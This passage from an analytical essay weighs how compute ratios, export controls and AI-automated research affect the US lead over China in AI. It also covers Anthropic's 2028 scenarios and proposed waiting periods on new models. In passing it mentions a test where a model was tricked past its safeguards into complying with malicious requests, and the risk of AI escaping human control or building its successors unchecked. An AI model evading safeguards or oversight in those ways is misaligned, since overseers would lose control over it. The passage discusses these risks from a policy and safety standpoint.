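The pooling has not happened. AI 2027's follow-up, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concludes that news would probably have emerged by now if the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects. The update still gives 12% as a reasonable estimate of China's share of world compute, but the share depends on the unit. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a similar exercise about Europe, puts it at 11.5% measured in electricity and only about 5% measured in H100e, because Chinese chips do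 less computation per watt.

### How the authors changed their dates

The scenario's first big milestone is a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, the authors' medians for this milestone ranged from 2028 to 2030, though each thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely year.

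They now forecast a slightly different milestone, the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The next update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It found that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and that at 75% the milestone would arrive in mid-2027.

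The dates matter because AI Futures Project expects the American compute advantage to be temporary. It thinks the lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if the chip controls are weakly enforced, but could last until 2035 or later if they are strictly enforced. Epoch AI's forecast is less favourable to China. It expects Huawei to still make less than 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2030. If Epoch AI is right, the American advantage would survive even if AGI were delayed by two or three years.

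### Converting a compute ratio into months

Suppose that the leader's compute grows by a factor of g every year, and that the rival's grows equally fast but is smaller by a factor of R. The rival reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown R-fold, so

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a twofold deficit costs about 5.5 months and a tenfold deficit about 18. Because the formula uses logarithms, each further halving of the rival's compute adds the same delay. Making a twofold deficit five times worse only slightly more than triples the lag.

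Better training methods shorten the lag if both sides get them at the same time. If they triple algorithmic efficiency each year, the rival's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year (4.5 × 3), and the lags fall to about 3 and 11 months.

Newer estimates of both growth factors are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used for frontier training runs grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for gains from better methods and data, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows the lag in months for several combinations of the two growth factors.

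| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods and data | Lag at 2:1 | Lag at 5:1 | Lag at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | None | 5.5 | 13 | 18 |
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 3.2 | 7.4 | 11 |
| 5 times | 2 times | 3.6 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 5 times | 10 times | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 5 times | 50 times | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 times | 10 times | 2.6 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

On the latest central estimates, a twofold compute deficit causes a delay of about two months. The assumptions in AI 2027 lead to a similar result. The scenario attributes half of normal progress to compute and half to algorithms, so OpenBrain's effective compute grows about 11.6-fold a year (3.4 × 3.4). At that rate, a 1.5- to 2-fold deficit implies a lag of two to three and a half months, which is at or below the bottom of the range that AI Futures Project gives.

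The gain from better methods is the least certain input. Epoch AI's author jokes that the estimate could change from one day to the next. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a gain of only about threefold a year, though it measured the cost of running models, not training them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly later developers could reproduce an existing level of capability with less compute, which is close to a follower's situation. A 60-fold annual gain would reduce the lag to about five months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

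Growth in training compute may also slow. Longer training runs are part of the reason it has outpaced chip sales, which now grow 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year and will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that most chips still serve other purposes. Once these companies can no longer lengthen training or increase their share of chips, their training compute can grow only as fast as chip production. With this slower growth, the same ratio produces a somewhat longer lag, as the last row of the table shows.

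The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of individual policies. If the November 2026 rule ended all of the renting that Zakaria estimated, Chinese companies would lose 36% of their compute. They would have had 1.56 times as much without the rule, so the formula gives a delay of one and a half to two months. Selling China 890,000 H200s would increase its 2.8 million H100e by about a third and speed it up by roughly one month. These figures assume that the change affects China's leading developers as much as everyone else.

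They also assume that the change lasts. The effect of a single loss fades quickly in a growing market. If a rival with 1 unit of compute loses half of it but still buys the 1.5 units it would have bought that year, it ends the year with 2 units instead of 2.5. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.25. At the older growth rates in the second row of the table, the delay shrinks from three months to one. A restriction that halves what the rival would otherwise buy each year keeps the ratio at 2.

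### If the rival's compute grows more slowly

A constant ratio requires both sides to grow at the same rate. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the rival's by a smaller factor h, and shared methods improve by a factor of e, the lag t years from now is

[ln(R) + t × ln(g/h)] / ln(h × e)

Slower growth hurts the rival twice. The ratio keeps increasing, and the rival takes longer to close any given ratio.

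Chinese forecasts suggest slow growth in AI compute. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the research firm IDC that China's total will rise from 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 2,782 by 2028, or about 1.4-fold a year. (An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second.) If the leader starts with five times China's compute and grows it 2.5-fold a year, while methods improve tenfold a year for both, China's lag rises from about 7 months to 15 in three years.

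However, the projection may already be out of date. The official Chinese figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops, about 50% more than IDC expected. APP's *China’s computing capacity projected to grow by over 40 percent annually* gives 725 exaflops for 2024. If both figures count the same things, China's compute grew 2.2-fold in a year, and at that rate the lag would rise from about 6 months to less than 8 over three years. Moderate disagreement about China's growth therefore changes the estimated lag in 2029 more than most disagreements about today's ratio do.

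### Whether one large cluster is enough

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas objects to calculations based on national totals. The paper forecasts that the United States will have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but Harithas argues that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match the best American company. A country with a third as many chips as its rival might still build an equally large cluster.

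Harithas thought that China could already match the largest American training clusters, which then had about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as those clusters grew to between 300,000 and a million. But Harithas wrote that this strategy would eventually "hit a wall", because a frontier model in 2030 might require millions of chips.

American clusters have grown quickly since then. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Huawei's Horinger site has roughly 100,000 H100e, so China has reached the size that Harithas described, but that is only about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

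Harithas counts chips without adjusting for their performance, which is part of the difficulty. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips are H20s or similar models, and 100,000 H20s have the arithmetic performance of only 15,000 H100s. China would need about 3 million Ascend 950s to match Colossus 2, twice the total number of chips Huawei is making this year.

China does not need to match the largest data centre to train a frontier model, though. The computation for GPT-6 Astra would take 400,000 H100s about three months at 30% of peak speed. Zakaria located 1.8 million H100e inside China, more than four times as many. Harithas's argument is therefore still correct for a single training run, if the government is willing to take chips from other users and engineers can make different kinds of chips work together.

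If training runs keep growing fivefold a year and China's stock of AI chips keeps growing between 1.4-fold and 2.2-fold a year, then at some point in 2028 a three-month frontier training run would need every AI chip in China. China would have more time if training runs grew more slowly.

A leading developer also needs far more compute than its final training run uses. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Dean expected that in late 2027 a leading company would use 20% of its compute for training runs and 35% for experiments. A country that can assemble one cluster large enough for a final training run can copy a known method at full scale, but it may fall behind in finding the next method.

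Pooling all the chips that Chinese companies own or rent would help with that. They total about 2.8 million H100e, more than OpenAI or any other American developer was using at the end of 2025. The chips inside China alone roughly equal OpenAI's total. But the leading American companies are growing quickly (OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025), and the United States could pool its chips too. In *AI 2027*, officials prepare a plan to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. With China at 10%, the seizure would restore the five-to-one ratio and add nearly three months to the lag at the latest growth rates.

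### When AI does the research

The calculations so far take the rate of progress as given for both sides. But if AI systems do the research that improves AI, the side with more compute can run more of them, find better methods sooner and extend its lead. How much the lead grows depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips for testing ideas.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a company short of chips can get similar results by choosing its experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers achieves little without more chips.

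Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a model in which the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, and F combines them according to the elasticity of substitution. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects further progress, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms also increase L, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI.

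If compute and labour are substitutes, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If they are complements, progress becomes explosive only when φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

The next table applies this model to a leader and a rival with half as much compute, using the illustrative values φ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Both sides start with equally good algorithms, and neither gets new chips or the other's methods. In the complements case, research depends only on compute.

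| Months after AI takes over research | Leader, substitutes | Rival, substitutes | Gap | Leader, complements | Rival, complements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 16 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 144 | 3.4 | 42 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

If the inputs to AI research are substitutes, a twofold difference in compute becomes a 42-fold difference in algorithms within a year. The leader's curve reaches infinity in the twelfth month, so something the model omits must slow progress before then. If the inputs are complements, the gap levels off and never exceeds a factor of four.

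Feedback can make a lead much more consequential without making it much longer. In both cases the rival needs twice as long as the leader to reach any given level. With substitutes, the delay is therefore never more than twelve months, but the gap can still be large because the leader makes an enormous amount of progress in that time.

If complements hold and both sides' compute keeps growing at the same rate, the rival's lag becomes constant. The rival has the compute that the leader had ln(R)/ln(g) years earlier, so it repeats the leader's research that much later. At fivefold growth a year (g = 5), a twofold deficit (R = 2) means a delay of about five months. The delay is longer than the two months in the earlier table because here each side has to discover its own methods. Leaks, publications and theft would bring the delay back down.

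### Two conflicting estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period, and the companies responded by buying far more of it per employee. This implies that they were treating compute as a substitute for labour, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

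The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier model. Those experiments have become more expensive because frontier models have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. Companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that researchers cannot do without them. This estimate put the elasticity at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

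The first estimate implies that a small compute gap could compound, and the second that it could not. Neither is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and lacked figures for most companies' research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, the ratio one news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent more on experiments than on final training runs that year, which also casts doubt on the ratio.

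*AI 2027*, an article by the AI Futures Project, takes a position between the two. It estimates that a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would have to share the same compute for experiments. In the scenario, OpenBrain therefore uses just 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. In August 2027, AI speeds up algorithmic progress 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold in China. China would need two and a half months to repeat one month of OpenBrain's research, so without leaks its lag would grow by a month and a half every month.

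The article also argues that compute matters so much that China's possible two- to fourfold advantage in talent would make little difference, but this seems inconsistent with its own numbers. In its figures, a thousandfold increase in the research workforce speeds research 25-fold. If every doubling had the same proportional effect, a fourfold increase would speed research about 1.9-fold. That could offset much of a twofold compute deficit while people still do most of the research, but it would matter far less once AI systems outnumber human researchers.

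### How much research AI does now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. It measures capability in points on an Epoch AI index whose frontier rises by about 14 points a year. On its calibration, self-sustaining acceleration would require each point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been around 9%.

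At 9% a point, research productivity would grow by a factor of about 3.3 over a year, but reaching the threshold would require a factor of 7. Feedback on the present scale can speed up progress, but it would fade without continued growth in compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their inputs are very uncertain and that the return has been increasing, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. A shortage of compute for experiments could still prevent a sustained acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more recent model but leaves that bottleneck for future research.

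Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI is doing much more of the work than a year ago. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

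If AI instantly did 26% of the work that people used to do, and people spent the time saved on the rest, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Estimates of the effect on programming alone vary widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold speed-up, while a study by the evaluation group METR found only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

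In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the change came very recently or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard.

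In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the harder part of research directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and the other 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

AI research also uses a lot of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. A company short of chips has to choose between giving its researchers that much help, running their experiments and serving its customers. A compute deficit can therefore begin to slow a rival's research well before AI can do all of that research.

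## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and what a lead of months is worth

At the latest growth rates, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is only about seven months behind. How much such a lead is worth to a government depends on what it can do with the time. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that a government can do a great deal with it, and that the United States and its allies could extend their lead over China to between 12 and 24 months if they act now.

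### The two scenarios

Both scenarios take place in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center".

In the first scenario, the United States has cracked down on smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and has tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a much stronger model, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and Washington can use its advantage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

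In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or allows more chip sales. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to work faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get deeper into other countries' infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba win customers in poorer countries with cheap data centres and models that are good enough.

The second scenario is close to the present, since China is already four to eight months behind by most measurements. Anthropic's introduction to the paper warns of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario Chinese models remain slightly weaker, and China gains its advantage by adopting them more quickly.

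Anthropic expects a lead in compute to become a lead in models. Better models would find more software vulnerabilities, guide more capable weapons and speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". It also expects a large lead to attract allies and give the United States more to bargain with.

The paper describes an ongoing contest and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had told the Commerce Department that the first nation to build powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". The newer position is easier to defend, but it makes a short lead less valuable, because a country that is six months late can still recover.

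### Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At the latest growth rates, that ratio implies a lag of about seven months if both countries get new training methods at the same time. If China had to discover every method itself, the lag would be about 18 months.

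The ratio could also keep growing. In its 2025 comment, Anthropic cited data from Epoch AI showing that American developers had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, while Chinese developers had increased theirs only threefold. If the ratio is five to one today, those rates continue, and both sides still share methods that improve tenfold a year, China's lag would grow from about six months to nine months by the end of 2028.

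So restricting chips is unlikely to produce the lead that Anthropic wants unless the United States also stops much of the copying. Anthropic therefore gives distillation nearly as much attention as chips in its paper. It asks Congress to clarify that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, and wants American companies to share information about them. But these proposals would not stop Chinese developers from learning from published research and American products.

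### The interests of Anthropic and Nvidia

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers whose models cost less, and it says some of those developers copy its models. It also needs more chips, and chips that Nvidia does not sell to China can go to American customers. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

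Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell to China. In *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (2026), Croucher recounts a Bloomberg report that in 2025 Nvidia's general counsel called the Commerce official in charge of export controls and asked about the investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia's chips to Chinese customers. Other chip companies lobby for stricter rules. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group that opposes the controls, points to a Reuters report that the American memory maker Micron is a driving force behind the MATCH Act. Micron competes with Chinese memory makers such as CXMT.

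These interests are a reason to check each company's claims, but they do not determine who is right. For example, Chinese developers themselves say they are short of compute, as Anthropic claims.

### What a few months can buy

Claude Mythos Preview provides the best evidence that months can matter. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in their software. That month, according to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. About five months later, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws.

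The five-month lead helped defenders, but how much depended on how quickly they used it. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days. A hospital or power company may take much longer to install one, and if attackers have a similar model by then, the lead will have helped it very little.

A lead of months is also worth more when AI improves quickly. By the latest central estimates, more compute and better methods together increase effective training compute 50-fold a year, so a six-month lead amounts to about seven times as much effective training compute. If AI took over more of the research, as Anthropic expects, six months would bring more progress, though a shortage of compute for experiments could limit the speedup.

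A leader can also spend the time on safety. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

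The year or two that Amodei wants for safety work is about as long as the lead in Anthropic's first scenario. But a country 18 months ahead that devoted a year to safety while its rival carried on would then be only six months ahead. The United States now leads by four to eight months, so it could not take a full year without falling behind unless China also slowed down.

Anthropic also argues that a close race makes everyone less careful. It says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. These figures are good reason to worry about careless Chinese models, but they do not show that a longer American lead would make American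 companies more careful. Those companies also race each other, and Amodei says they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Even if China were two years behind, each of them would still have a close American competitor.

### Why a lead may be worth less

Many critics think Anthropic has not shown how a better model becomes national power. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks what it would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He adds that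 if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

The Internet Governance Project makes a similar argument about adoption. It rejects the idea that superintelligence is imminent and cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain power more by using a technology throughout their economies than by inventing it first. It doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war between the United States and China. It notes that in the recent war with Iran, the United States had better chips, aircraft and intelligence but could neither make the Iranian government surrender nor keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

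The Iranian example shows that better technology does not guarantee victory, but a lead could still be useful. The war also provides little evidence about systems much more capable than today's.

A lead survives slow adoption if both sides are equally slow. If the American and Chinese armed forces both need three years to put a new model to use, the side that gets it six months earlier still finishes six months earlier. To erase that lead, the follower would have to put the model to use in at least six months less time than the leader. A six-month lead is easy to lose this way, but a two-year lead is much harder.

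Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks China is counting on faster adoption. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts models one or two years behind, spends about a decade catching up in chips, and meanwhile puts AI into factories, robots and drones sooner than the United States does. Alexander thinks this makes sense for a government that does not expect superintelligence, because one that did would worry much more about being a year behind. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them more effectively.

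Theft is a more direct threat. A country that steals a model's weights gets the finished model without repeating the training or discovering the methods. The leader would then be ahead only in running more copies and in building the next model. A lead that exists mainly in unreleased models therefore depends on the security of the companies that hold them. That security takes a lot of work. Anthropic recently found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

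The lead could also provoke the rival. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, warns that neither country will let the other reach AGI first without responding. A government that believed its rival was close to AGI might attack the rival's data centres through hacking or with weapons. Because TSMC makes the most advanced chips in Taiwan, Beijing might also act against the island when it otherwise would not. The essay argues that each side's beliefs about the other's progress may matter more than who is ahead.

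If so, the danger may be greatest in the scenario Anthropic prefers. A country that is falling further behind each year has more reason to use force or to race harder than one that is a few months behind and can hope to catch up. Anthropic expects the reverse, and calls an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Neither view has a close precedent to support it. China has so far retaliated economically, with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths.

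The two sides also disagree about cooperation. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticizes Anthropic for asking Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue. The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls have blocked an international safety regime, which cannot work without China. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead. There has since been some progress without such a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less of either country than a limit on AI development would, so it is weak evidence about harder negotiations.

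### Controls for AGI in 2028 and for AGI in 2040

Export controls can affect who leads when AGI arrives only if they take effect before then. Limits on chip sales work fairly quickly. A buyer needs perhaps six to 12 months to get and install chips, and a developer needs another six to 18 months to build a model with them. The limits therefore start to affect new models after about one to two years, and affect the running of existing models sooner.

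Limits on chipmaking machines take much longer to have an effect. Restrictions adopted in 2025 would begin to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect models around 2030. Limits on HBM fall somewhere in between. The table applies these delays to U.S. decisions made at the end of 2026.

| Measure | First effect on Chinese models | Value if AGI comes in 2028 | Value if AGI comes in 2040 |
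|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on renting chips abroad | 2027 | High | Low, once China can make enough chips |
| Limits on chip sales | Late 2027 to late 2028 | Moderate to high | Low, once China can make enough chips |
| Limits on HBM | Between 2028 and 2031 | Low | Moderate, until Chinese makers catch up |
| Limits on chipmaking machines | Around 2031 | Almost none | High, unless China learns to build the machines |

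If AGI arrives in 2028, the United States should therefore concentrate on chip sales, chip rentals, smuggling and the security of its models. New limits on selling chipmaking machines to China would come too late, although a ban on servicing the machines already there could reduce production sooner. But the 2019 ban on sending EUV machines to China was visibly holding back SMIC by 2023 and will still be doing so in 2028.

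A government that expects AGI in 2028 can also largely ignore the risk of Chinese self-sufficiency in chips, because a Chinese industry that catches up in the mid-2030s will be too late to affect the outcome. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 when it wrote that the window for export controls "is now—not later".

If AGI arrives in 2040, a one-month delay in 2027 is worth very little, because China will have replaced nearly all the chips it uses today several times over. Its computing power will depend mainly on whether its factories can make competitive chips, so export controls on chipmaking machines will matter most. Those controls could still restrict China in the 2030s because EUV machines are extremely difficult to build, although China has 14 years to build them.

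The drawbacks of the controls therefore matter much more in a long contest. Chinese suppliers provided 35% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2025, up from less than 15% before the controls, according to figures cited by the Internet Governance Project. Since December 2025, companies that want to add factory capacity there have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The group also cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have reduced the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion in total, and that of the targeted Chinese companies by $18 billion. The estimate doesn't measure the security benefits, but the losses could leave American companies with less money for research, which would matter more by 2040 than by 2028.

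CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the resulting split in Washington. One camp wants to keep the best technology at home. The other wants to export American technology aggressively to make it the world's standard, fearing that strict controls will encourage foreign alternatives that eventually surpass American products. The second approach takes many years to work, so it makes little sense for someone who expects AGI in 2028.

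Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a government has to weigh the effects of export controls if it comes early and if it comes late. Suppose that strict controls would lengthen the American lead by six months if AGI came before 2032, but shorten it by 12 months if AGI came later, because China would by then have built a stronger chip industry. If a month of lead is equally valuable in both cases, the controls are worthwhile only if the chance of AGI before 2032 is above two-thirds. If they would shorten the lead by only three months in the later case, the chance has to be above only one-third. People who want the same thing can therefore disagree about export controls solely because their forecasts differ.

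A government can lift a ban on chip sales at any time, but it cannot recover chips it has let a rival buy. It also cannot undo a foreign chip industry that its controls helped to create. Alexander doubts that selling chips would prevent such an industry, since China wants to make its own chips whatever the United States does. If he is right, restricting sales does little harm in the long run, and the case for it is strong even if AGI is far away.

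### Safety rules and the lead

The United States can also lose part of its lead by slowing itself down. Opponents of AI safety laws often warn that such laws would let China win. Alexander responded in 2025 by estimating how much the laws would cost.

Bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers. Alexander put the cost of the tests at about $25 million for a company whose next training run might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, or around a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that paperwork, staff and delays would bring the cost closer to 1%. He added another 1% for future requirements such as outside audits and chips that report their location. At a total of 2%, a tenfold American advantage in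 compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. By that conversion, a 2% increase in training costs would shorten the lead by three to six days. At the latest growth rates, where a tenfold advantage equals a lead of only seven months, it would shorten the lead by about two days. The table shows the effects of larger changes.

| Change | Loss at Alexander's conversion | Loss at the latest growth rates |
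|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days | 2 days |
| Safety rules add 10% to training costs | 15 to 30 days | 9 days |
| Chip sales cut the compute ratio from 10 to 2 | 8 to 17 months | 5 months |

The last row uses Alexander's reading of the Institute for Progress's figures on selling Nvidia's B30A to China. Although those figures covered only chips made in 2026, he reads them as showing that the sales would have reduced the US lead far more than the safety rules would. Alexander accuses people of ignoring the larger effect when they oppose safety laws because of competition with China but support chip exports.

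His estimate covers only modest rules. If ten measures each raised training costs by 10%, they would together multiply the cost by 2.6 and, by his conversion of cost into time, take five to ten months off the lead. He also leaves out rules that mainly delay companies rather than raise their costs. But some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Requirements to protect model weights make theft harder, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

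### Waiting before using a new model

Under Amodei's proposal of November 2026, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can understand and control them.

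A 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with their previous models. The Straits Times reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Taking away all that help would therefore delay progress by slightly less than half of the waiting time. Taking away only the newest model would cause a shorter delay, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would currently delay progress by under 30 to 45 days per model. The delay would grow as each new model became more useful for research. If a new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, a 90-day wait would delay progress by 81 days. The rule would thus slow companies most when AI was speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is needed.

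If American companies each trained two such models a year, the waits would delay them by up to two or three months annually, based on METR's figure. Over several years, that could erase a lead of four to eight months. The lead over China would probably shrink by less than the full delay, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also get those models later.

Stricter export controls could offset some of the delay. Ending all of China's rental of chips abroad would set it back by an estimated one and a half to two months, which would cover part of a 90-day wait. Amodei relies on this connection between export controls and how long the United States can delay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, and that he argues the United States is far enough ahead to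 take reasonable precautions.

For now, Anthropic has committed to waiting only 14 days, which by METR's figure sets it back less than a week per model. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race among American companies. The national lead shrinks much less when one company waits, because OpenAI and Google can continue. A voluntary delay can therefore badly hurt a company's position against its American rivals even when the country's lead is easily long enough to absorb it. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time earlier that month.

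In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers both waiting periods far too short. He calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. He thinks a company that risks destroying the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei rejects demands for a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he says authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

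Häggström's calculation shows that short waits cannot supply the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. Six 90-day waits would add at most about 18 months, but that is far longer than the current US lead. A delay that long would require a much larger lead or China's agreement to slow down. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that when American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Chinese authorities, President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all dismissed their concerns as fearmongering.

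## Proposed training caps that are lowered over time

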